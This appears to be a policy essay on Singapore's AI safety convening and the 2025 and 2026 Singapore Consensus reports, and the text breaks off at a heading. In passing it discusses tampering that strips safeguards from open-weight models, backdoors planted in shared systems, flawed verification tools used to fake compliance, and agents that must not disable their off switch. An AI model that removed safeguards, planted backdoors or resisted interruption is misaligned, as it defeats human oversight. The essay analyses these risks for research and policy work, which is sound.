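# Whether Singapore's AI safety convening can survive the US retreat from multilateral cooperation

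## What Singapore hosts and what changed around it

The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE) is a meeting in Singapore where researchers, company staff and officials from rival countries, including the United States and China, try to agree on which problems in AI safety research to work on first. AI safety research here means technical work on testing AI systems, making them reliable and keeping them under human control. Singapore's government held the first exchange on 26 April 2025 and the second in May 2026, and each time the participants produced a report on research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second exchange. It lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well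 as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

The first exchange followed an international AI summit in Paris. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the 2025 report, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. Since then the US government has come to treat AI safety mainly as a matter of security and competition, and the Chinese government has promoted international AI bodies of its own. In 2026 the two governments also began talking directly.

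### What a host controls

Convening means bringing parties together by supplying the place, invitations, agenda and drafting staff, without power to bind anyone who comes. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide to organising meetings between American and Chinese AI experts, and much of its advice concerns these choices. Organisers can invite people who are likely to engage constructively, and add guests from third countries so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. They can fill the agenda with technical questions, which participants can more often answer together than political ones. If the full meeting deadlocks, they can split it into working groups.

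The organiser also decides how confidential the event is. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They are less sure about withholding the guest list from the public, and they do not think an organiser could or should hide it from governments. Withholding names from the public can protect guests from political backlash, but it may make the event less credible and deny guests credit for attending. Singapore prints the contributors' names and employers at the front of the report.

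A host can influence the result most through drafting, and Singapore shares that work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on existing research agendas from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from British and American government bodies. For the 2026 update, the drafters sent a text to a steering committee of 14 and to all participants, then revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comment, aiming to keep the points of broad agreement. Four of the seven people on the secretariat worked for the Singapore government. The others came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. People from rival institutions can easily put their names to a text made this way, but it is unlikely to commit any of them to much.

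Beyond that, a host has little power. Guest and colleagues point out that when governments are invited, the organiser usually chooses which ones, but each government chooses whom to send. A researcher who agrees with everything said at the meeting may have little influence over an employer at home, and Guest and colleagues warn that trust suffers when other participants forget this. The host also cannot make anyone fund the research that the meeting recommends.

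A neutral venue is a host that rival parties both accept, even if it is not impartial on every question. The Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms, lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Other groups avoided Pugwash because they found it too anti-communist. In October 2023, Guest and colleagues cited Pugwash as a warning about funding and named Singapore and Switzerland as suitable locations because each had fairly good relations with both the United States and China.

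### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials negotiate with officials. In Track 1.5, officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts, and in Track 2, only private experts take part. These definitions come from a discussion among three specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). One of them, Jennifer Staats, stresses that officials in Track 1.5 talks can go beyond their government's talking points, try out an idea before it becomes policy, and keep a channel open if official talks collapse. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and had become Track 1 by the end.

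Her colleague Johnny Walsh adds that unofficial talks almost always reach a point where governments have to take over. Staats, too, thinks they work best when they are somehow connected to the formal policy process, for instance when participants brief their ministries afterwards. Some officials doubt that they work at all. Ryan Hass, a former US official, said in a discussion at Brookings, the Washington think tank, that he had met scepticism about Track 2 both in government and after leaving it.

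The ISE is closest to Track 1.5. Its 2026 contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's information technology ministry, alongside academics and companies. It is one of many unofficial meetings. Concordia AI counted 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. One long-running series pairs the Brookings Institution with Beijing's Tsinghua University, and its teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

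### Why rivals might share safety research

A government that believes it is ahead in AI has reason to keep its methods to itself, but it may still gain from sharing safety research, because a rival's accident could hurt everyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War example. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from avoiding an accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bengio and colleagues make the same argument with a commercial example, noting that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. They call such topics "areas of mutual interest".

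The difficulty is that safety and capability overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, is a safety technique that also makes models perform better. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in cooperating with a rival:

- The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It may help the rival catch up.
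- It may expose secrets, since a joint study of AI-enabled cyberattacks could require each side to describe its own weak points.
- It may give a hostile partner the chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system.

Bucknall and colleagues weigh four fields of research against these dangers and find two easier for rivals to work on together. One is verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The other is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They do not rule out shared infrastructure or joint testing of models, but these look harder. Organisers of unofficial talks also worry about leaks. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that participants may spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues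 add that institutions may refuse to send people if they fear this.

Agreeing on a list of priorities carries little of that risk because it gives away few secrets, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will do the work. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views and then pursue them separately. They call doing the work together collaboration, and give the example of the American and British AI safety institutes jointly testing models.

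### Singapore and its agencies

Singapore is a small state that depends on trade. The US military uses its bases under a 1990 agreement, and American companies are its largest foreign investors. China is its largest trading partner. During Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's visit to China in November 2026, the two governments welcomed the start of talks on upgrading their free trade agreement (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Wong said on the visit that Singapore wanted to stay open to technology from both China and the US. He gave the example of driverless cars. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

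The government takes the same approach to AI rules. It has compared its AI testing framework, item by item, with the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and has completed a similar exercise with a Chinese state research academy. It did this so that companies working in both markets would not have to do their compliance work twice.

Two bodies handle AI safety. One is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. It sets baseline AI safety policy, deals with foreign governments and institutes, and supplies staff for the ISE. It also promotes the technology industry, which may be why the case made at the ISE for safety research is partly commercial. Bengio and colleagues argue that doubts about safety are holding back the adoption of AI.

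The Singapore AI Safety Institute does the technical work. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the best-known ones, and the American one was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works on it in partnership with IMDA. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes tests of how well models and their safeguards work in languages other than English, and of whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) leak data while doing routine jobs. The institute ran the data leak tests with its Korean counterpart and has done language work with Japan's and Canada's. These projects are small, but unlike the Consensus, they are collaboration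 in Bucknall and colleagues' sense.

### What changed, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both the US and China endorse its declaration.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.
- 22 May 2024: Singapore designates its AI safety institute, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).
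- November 2024: The US and Chinese presidents agree to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.
- 26 April 2025: Singapore holds the first ISE and publishes the Consensus in May.
- 3 February 2026: Experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publish the second International AI Safety Report (2026), shortly before India's AI summit.
- 13–15 May 2026: Donald Trump visits Beijing and agrees with Xi Jinping to open a government dialogue on AI, as announced in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
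- 18–19 May 2026: Singapore holds the second ISE and publishes the new Consensus in July.
- 17 July 2026: China forms AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai, Asia Times reports.
- 26 September 2026: The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports.
- 26 September 2026: Singapore's foreign minister proposes a UN treaty on AI safety, as Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports.
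- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

Trump and Xi reached their agreement in May 2026, days before the second exchange opened. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct US-China talks on AI safety. Singapore therefore built up its meeting largely while the two governments were not talking to each other about AI safety.

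*APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that he called for more cooperation with China on "super intelligence", his name for AI. The two positions are compatible, since a president can refuse rules that many governments write together and still bargain with one of them. That combination is uncomfortable for Singapore, and two days later Wong cautioned against a "G3" order run by the United States, China and Russia.

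China and the United States are also looking for partners in Southeast Asia. China has invited Singapore to join its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the United States leads a rival coalition, Pax Silica. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Singapore will chair in 2027, has no common position on either, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

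### What it would mean to survive

Whether Singapore's convening can survive the American retreat depends on what "survive" means. In the weakest sense, it survives if Singapore pays for a third exchange and people come, which is largely up to Singapore.

In a stronger sense, the convening survives if both sides still attend. Who counts as a side matters, because American companies and universities can keep sending people after the US government has stopped sending officials. An exchange without American officials would still be useful to scientists, but less useful for governments to sound each other out.

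In the most demanding sense, the convening survives only if the meetings still lead some funder, company or government to do something it would not have done otherwise. Attendance is weak evidence of this counterfactual value, since people also go to conferences that change nothing. The influence could outlast the meetings if others took up the priorities and Singapore then stopped hosting.

Four views of what the convening is now worth compete:

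- Exchange between scientists can outlast the withdrawal of governments, because researchers on both sides face the same technical problems and do not need a treaty to discuss them.
- Neutral venues matter most in a crisis, when official talks have broken down and each side needs another way to reach the other.
- Small-state venues are marginal, because Washington and Beijing can now talk directly and the decisions that count are made in their governments and companies.
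- Singapore should move from hosting talks to proposing rules, as it did at the UN in September 2026 and again in October, when Wong suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, described in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

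## The case that exchange between scientists outlasts government withdrawal

Scientific exchange may outlast government withdrawal because it requires little from governments. No government has to sign the Singapore Consensus or pay for the research it recommends. Both reports state that contributors do not speak for their employers, so even officials can take part without committing their ministries. The participants write a list of research problems, which gives competitors little they could use. If Washington stops sending officials, researchers at Berkeley and Tsinghua will still want to know why a model's safeguards are so easy to remove, and they can still meet in Singapore to discuss it.

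American and Chinese researchers have collaborated before with little help from their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that they work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and then kept that place. AI did not reach the agenda of a US-China presidential summit until 2023. However, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, and the figures stop before 2023, so they can't show whether collaboration continued after Washington changed course in 2025.

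### How the two reports were made

In 2025 a planning committee of eight academics produced a consultation draft. Three of them worked in the United States, two in China, two in Canada and one in Singapore. The organisers sent the draft to all participants, who discussed it at the meeting on 26 April. Five writing coordinators, two of them from IMDA, handled the text over several rounds of comment. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay by IMDA officials on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the result as a "living document" that will change as technology does and as feedback comes in.

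The 2026 report updates that text, and more organisations contributed to it. The steering committee grew to 14 members, five from organisations in China and four from American ones. It also included people from outside universities, such as Lee Wan Sie of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute changed roles between the two meetings. In 2025 their staff appeared among the individual contributors. In 2026 they helped to run the process, and not only through the secretariat:

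- Concordia AI's Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, with Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge. Concordia AI also had a seat on the steering committee and a second writing coordinator.
- The Future of Life Institute supplied a writing coordinator. Max Tegmark, whom the 2025 report listed under MIT, sat on the steering committee under the institute's name.

A Beijing organisation and an American one therefore each had someone involved from the committee stage to the final edit. This probably helped make the text acceptable to readers in both countries, but it does not make the text representative of opinion in either, since both organisations exist to promote AI safety.

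Nobody signed the finished report the way a diplomat signs a communiqué. Bengio and colleagues describe the process without mentioning a vote or a procedure for recording dissent. A name on the list of contributors shows that someone took part, but not that they accept every paragraph.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Attendance | More than 100 people from 11 countries | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
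| Committee | 8 academics | 14 people from universities, laboratories, non-profits, an industry body and IMDA |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing AI agents |

Attendance at the exchange held steady through a year in which the US government became less interested in AI safety. This fits the view that exchange between scientists outlasts government withdrawal, although the mix of people attending may still have changed.

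### What the reports contain

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts the field into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by auditing a model or testing whether it helps novices plan an attack. Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it to that specification and checking the result. Control means monitoring the system after release and stepping in if it misbehaves. The paper calls this defence in depth, because each layer may catch failures that the previous one missed.

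In 2025, societal resilience was a single paragraph at the end of the control chapter. Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough. The new chapter covers tracking how AI spreads and is used, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as a way to identify them online. Its practical recommendations include patching software faster and acting on supply chains to guard against biological attacks. Elsewhere in the report, acting on supply chains means screening commercial DNA orders. Resilience is also a convenient subject for rivals, because a country can prepare its hospitals and networks for an attack without first agreeing with others on who should have prevented it.

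The companion report deals with AI agents and sets out ten principles, grouped by the stage at which they matter most.

Design and development:

- **Least privilege:** an agent has only the access that its current task requires.
- **Traceable identity:** others can tell which agent acted and on whose authority.
- **Auditability:** the agent's actions leave a record that shows any tampering.

Testing and deployment:

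- **Validated deployment:** developers learn an agent's limits before release and widen its use in stages.
- **Adversarial resilience:** the agent withstands attacks, including attacks through its tools and suppliers.
- **Multi-agent stability:** one agent's error does not spread through a group of them.

Operation and monitoring:

- **Runtime assurance:** operators notice when an agent drifts outside its authorised behaviour and contain it.
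- **Interruptibility:** people can stop an agent, and it cannot disable the switch.
- **Legibility:** people can follow how the agent reached a decision.
- **Human oversight:** a person reviews high-stakes or irreversible actions.

The companion identifies rules and practices that separate authorities and companies had already adopted. One of the clearest is least privilege. Singapore's guidance asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises against letting agents run with administrator rights, and in the United States CAISI and its parent agency have suggested graded levels of trust. OpenAI and DeepSeek both run agents inside isolated environments. This overlap is better evidence of agreement than a show of hands at a conference, because each organization reached its position independently and had some stake in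 it.

In one example, Alibaba and two American companies, Cisco and Okta, jointly wrote a framework for authorising what AI agents may do, with strict access controls and rules for passing authority from one agent to another. Chinese and American companies can evidently still do technical work together when their products have to connect. But Bengio and colleagues do not credit Singapore with bringing the three together, so the example is stronger evidence for technical exchange in general than for Singapore as a venue.

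### What agreement on open-weight models consists of

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. The 2025 report dealt with open-weight models mainly in a paragraph on tampering. Bengio and colleagues gave them their own section and named them among the year's critical priorities. They are a useful case to follow because the participants' commercial interests differ. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models, while Anthropic keeps its models closed.

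The text begins with a shared account of the problem. On common benchmarks, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and block abusive users. Someone who downloads a model can switch the filters off and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. The text also describes the benefits of open weights, which spread power more widely and let outside researchers study models closely.

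They then set out three lines of research:

- **Filtering the training data.** A model that never learned dangerous material has less for an attacker to recover. In one experiment, researchers removed text about biological hazards before training. The model was then over ten times more resistant to learning that material through later retraining than models protected by standard methods applied after training. Researchers do not yet know which other capabilities this works for.
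- **Unlearning that lasts.** Here developers try to remove a capability from a finished model. The best methods hold out for only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is a small amount of work for an attacker. The 2025 drafters had reported that tampering often undid safeguards within dozens of steps. The two figures cover different sets of techniques, so they are weak evidence of progress.
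- **Testing for the worst case.** Before release, a developer would deliberately retrain its own model for harm to see what it could do. Few developers do this now, and nobody has a rigorous way to estimate the worst case.

The agreement does not extend to which models developers should release. The drafters write that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, that others might hold back science or concentrate power if kept closed, and that still others might be dangerous either way. They do not say which models belong in each group, or set a capability level above which a developer should withhold the weights. Staff of Alibaba and Anthropic could both accept these statements without changing what their employers release.

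The participants agreed on a diagnosis and on which technical problems remain unsolved. They also called managing these risks an area of mutual interest. Their agreement is useful to a doctoral student choosing a topic, or to a funder who wants to know whether Chinese and American experts see the same gap, but it does not help a government decide whether to restrict open models.

### Which research rivals can share

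The mutual-interest argument does not require goodwill between the two sides. A rival's accident can do harm abroad and turn the public against a technology everywhere, which Bengio and colleagues worry would slow adoption for all developers. Some safety research gives its owner hardly any competitive advantage. A purely self-interested company or government should therefore be willing to share it, even with a rival.

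The case depends on how much research meets the last condition. The 2025 definition of an area of mutual interest required that developers would find it in their own interest to share results widely. The weaker 2026 definition requires only that collaborating carries "minimal downside risks". Research that is low-risk to share may still go undone if each side waits for the other to pay for it.

The drafters chose mostly modest examples. Shared filters for keeping child abuse material and bioweapon protocols out of training data are easy to pass on, and no developer benefits from having such content. Other modest examples are common thresholds for unacceptable risk, shared systems for reporting incidents, and standard protocols for agents. A more ambitious example is hardware built into AI chips that can prove what ran on them, and how much, without revealing the details. If it worked, each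 side could check that the other was keeping an agreement.

Both reports draw on Bucknall and colleagues, who rated each of their four fields against the four dangers of working with a rival.

| Field | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
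| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because writing them codifies what everyone already knows. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident without describing any system they own. The danger is political, since states and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries, and such bargaining can degrade the science.

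Verification also scores well, because the parties can decide in advance which claims to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. In practice, though, an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see how the building is guarded, and a partner who helps design a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

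Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and a partner with access could tamper with it. But Bucknall and colleagues note that general software for running tests, such as Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably reveals nothing sensitive about a country's systems.

Evaluations are harder to judge. To learn the most a model can do, testers have to get its best performance, and the methods they use can also improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons also requires expertise that governments guard. Tests for bias or false statements don't require such expertise, and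 testing across languages benefits from foreign partners. Singapore has already organised an exercise of this kind. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, experts from several Southeast Asian countries, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested models against the region's languages and values.

These ratings show why it is easier to agree that open-weight safety is a priority than to work on it together. Filtering training data is fairly safe to discuss, but retraining a model to be harmful, in order to find the worst it could do, is the kind of elicitation that Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive. A joint team would learn how to strip a model's safeguards and what the model could do without them. American and Chinese researchers can therefore have good reason to run such tests separately, even if both consider them urgent.

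The ratings are judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare the benefits of cooperating in each field. All the authors worked at Western institutions, so the paper doesn't show what Chinese security officials would consider safe. The paper and the Consensus also aren't independent of each other, because Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann co-wrote both, and Ben Bucknall contributed to the 2026 report.

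### Whether agreement means much when nothing is demanded

A sceptic can reply that consensus was easy because nobody who attended had to give up a product, move money or accept an inspection. Singapore's government writes on its web page for the finished report that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", and a document with that aim is likely to emphasise points of agreement. A long list of topics also makes agreement easier, because participants can accept a topic they think is pointless alongside the one they came for.

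"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" acknowledges in its conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to rank the objectives. That is a serious gap in a document about priorities. Nobody asked the participants to divide a fixed budget, which would have required them to say what to fund last.

Still, the text is less bland than the objection implies, and it makes claims that are awkward for employees of AI companies to be associated with. It warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". It says researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, and that market incentives alone had not been enough to avoid them. It also cautions against "safetywashing", or presenting work as safety research when it adds nothing to safety. Its concern is with scalable oversight, in which weaker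 systems or people with AI help supervise stronger systems, because developers could use such methods to build models that humans cannot reliably monitor. It adds that a race between global powers is not in the interest of any nation's people.

They could probably do so because a disclaimer made clear that they were not speaking for their companies. The disclaimer also means that no company has accepted the criticism, so an employer can ignore the report without breaking a promise. Bengio and colleagues call the report a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and write that technical solutions will be far from sufficient without robust policies.

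The best answer to the sceptic is that governments can learn something even from a modest agreement. Before the 2025 meeting, an official in Washington or Beijing could reasonably have wondered whether the other side's scientists regarded loss of control as a real research problem or as a pretext for slowing a competitor. Scientists from both countries have now helped to write two texts that treat it as a real problem. The texts are some evidence of what those scientists think, though not of what their governments think. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the agreement changes what anyone funds or builds.

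### What the drafters left out

Both reports exclude research on AI policy and concentrate on general-purpose systems. Excluding policy makes technical agreement easier because participants avoid the subjects on which their governments are furthest apart. The 2025 report describes a split between experts who thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI within several years and those who thought it likely, and it recommends research that might narrow the gap.

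Some passages disappeared or softened between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had a paragraph on resisting harmful distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training a new model to imitate it. The 2026 chapter on building systems has no equivalent. The 2025 version also described chips that could block a computing job that failed a security check. The 2026 passage on such chips covers proving what has run on them and keeping the rest private. Both changes removed material likely to divide a leading company from one trying to catch up. Bengio and colleagues do not explain the changes, which may be ordinary editing.

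The companion report also has a large omission. Its principles address agents that malfunction or are hijacked or misused, but not an agent that works exactly as built and effectively pursues the wrong goal, which the report describes as a broader systemic risk. The principles also leave out how to retire an agent safely, and the report calls for more research on harm to people who never used one.

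### What scientists still need from governments

Scientists may need their government's permission for an exchange even when no government has to sign anything. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics who work with colleagues in a rival country may already have to assess whether others could misuse the results, look into a partner's military links, check names against sanctions lists and consult the US list of export-controlled goods. These rules can also tighten. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions that seem adequate for an ordinary subject may no longer be enough once its security risks become clear, as with early nuclear research. A disclaimer that participants attend as individuals would not exempt an American professor from a rule against the trip.

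The historical precedents also support the case less than they first appear to, because governments arranged every one of them. The United States government chose to share basic designs for nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union, Open Skies was a treaty, and space agencies built the International Space Station. These precedents do show that rivals can gain from technical cooperation. The co-authored papers and the companies' joint work on agents are closer to what Singapore hosts, but they depend on Washington and Beijing continuing to regard such contact as harmless.

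## The case that neutral venues matter most in a crisis

Some people who work on relations between Washington and Beijing think a neutral meeting place is most valuable when those relations break down, as they do from time to time. Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, made this argument to his counterparts in 2023. He told them that accidents will happen, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Governments then need formal and informal channels to stop the accident from turning into a fight. Ng (2023) warned in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen* that these channels take time to build and that it is too late to start building them during a crisis.

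He was worried because the two countries had let so many contacts lapse. Their ministers held the last annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue in 2016. China's navy last joined the American-led RIMPAC exercise that year, and the defence ministers last visited each other's countries in 2018.

Others make the same case. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said of Taiwan that governments must "prepare the offramps ahead of time", according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper. Dylan Welch applied the idea to AI in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), urging Trump and Xi to start building the channels they would need once the risks became harder to ignore.

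In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says it helps to start early because officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Outsiders can work through a problem first, he says, and governments can disown the result if they dislike it. In the same discussion, Ryan Hass cites the Biden administration's one round of AI talks with China as an example of what happens without that groundwork. He calls the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

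On this view, a quiet year doesn't show that a venue is unnecessary. That makes the claim hard to test, because in calm times a venue that will prove vital looks the same as one that nobody will ever need.

Ng meant mainly military contacts, and Welch meant channels between the two governments. None of the people cited above was talking about the ISE, so the idea that it would serve the same purpose is an inference from their argument. Judging that inference requires separating three things a venue might provide in a crisis: a place to meet, people who already know whom to call, and agreed terms for describing what went wrong.

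### A place to meet

Sometimes neither side will travel to the other. When Xi Jinping met Ma Ying-jeou, then Taiwan's president, on 7 November 2015, neither government recognised the other, so a visit to either capital would have raised the question of each leader's official status. They met in Singapore, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015), in *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to media queries on the announcement*, said that both sides had asked for its help. It also recalled that Singapore had hosted the Wang-Koo talks between them in 1993, so the two sides were returning to a place where they had already held successful talks.

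When Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in 2018, the location gave neither man "home-court advantage", Duyeon Kim, a researcher in Seoul, told the Los Angeles Times in *And the winner is* (2018). Singapore had not volunteered to host. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong said officials sounded out his government, went quiet for a while and then agreed. When the summit was briefly called off, Singapore kept preparing. In the Prime Minister's Office's *CNN Interview with PM Lee Hsien Loong (Jun 2018)*, Lee said "we are the tea and coffee pourers", with no influence over the agenda or the outcome.

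Hosting the US-North Korea summit took considerable work. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the BBC that a North Korean advance team spent weeks in the city walking the grounds and checking hotels. He flew to Pyongyang to go over the details. In an interview published as *Edited Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Interview* (2018), he attributed the choice of Singapore to its neutrality, its reputation for security and its long relations with both countries. North Korea had kept an embassy there since the 1970s. Hosting cost about $12 million, according to the Inquirer's *Singapore spent $12 million on US-North Korea summit*, less than Lee had estimated.

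A host can provide a place to meet without knowing anything about nuclear weapons or AI. It needs good relations with both sides, competent police, money and a willingness to hold talks at short notice.

Singapore clearly has these things, but so do other countries. The organisers of the 2018 summit also considered the Korean Demilitarized Zone, Ulaanbaatar, Geneva and Stockholm (KAXE, *Why Was Singapore Chosen To Host The Summit?*, 2018). American and Chinese AI experts held a Track 2 meeting in Thailand in May 2024 (Vincent, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). Trump and Xi also don't currently need a third country to host them. When they agreed to open their AI channel in September 2026, they confirmed two further meetings that year, one in China and one in the United States (CNA, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026).

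### Someone to call

One of Ng's own examples involved no neutral venue. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general, carried his brother's offer to the Soviet ambassador in Washington, where both men were based. It was enough that Kennedy could speak for the president and the ambassador could reach Moscow.

A host can help people get to know each other in this way by inviting them back. Guest and colleagues describe a trade-off between inviting new people each time, so that more people meet, and inviting the same people, so that they come to trust each other. They also recommend leaving time for social events. It is hard to get to know people remotely. During three years when most American and Chinese experts could talk only online, short calls across distant time zones made candid discussion almost impossible, according to an essay in China-US Focus,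 a website of commentary on US-China relations.

The ISE may be better placed to help in a crisis than most unofficial meetings. According to another essay on the same website, Track 2 talks on AI have mostly drawn foreign policy and military professionals. Singapore's contributors include people from the companies whose models might be involved in an incident. An engineer at Alibaba may well have met one from OpenAI there, but it is unclear whether either company would let them talk to each other during an incident.

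The hotline agreed at the Xi–Ma meeting shows how quickly a connection can fail. One of the summit's few results, it linked senior officials on the two sides and opened on 30 December 2015 with a call between Taiwan's minister for mainland affairs and his Chinese counterpart. The Taiwanese side expected it to help "in urgent matters", according to AFP's *Taiwan, China launch hotline after historic summit* (2015). Less than five months later Taiwan had a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, who would not endorse the idea that Taiwan and the mainland are part of one China. Beijing suspended official communications, as Hong Kong Free Press (2016) reported, and backdated the break to the day she took office.

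By 2022 the hotline had not rung once during her presidency, according to Alexander Huang, a former deputy minister quoted in BusinessWorld. Taiwanese officials still had their counterparts' mobile numbers, but nobody in Beijing answered. One person familiar with Taiwan's policy suggested to Reuters that Beijing was ignoring the calls deliberately.

Some contact continued. Two semi-official organisations, whose heads had held the 1993 talks in Singapore, kept exchanging faxes about routine business, and Chinese officials sometimes acted on Taiwanese requests without replying to them. A chat group of more than 100 scholars from both sides kept going through the tension over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but a person familiar with the group said that it "doesn't carry weight". The contacts that lasted had the least authority, which gives reason to hope that the ISE would survive a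 crisis but also to doubt that it would help to end one.

American officials have had similar trouble reaching Beijing. They couldn't get through to their counterparts after the Belgrade bombing. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that when the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried a crisis phone line during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call. He adds that China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues after Pelosi's visit. In such cases a crisis line does not help, because refusing to talk is a way of showing anger.

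### The Shangri-La Dialogue

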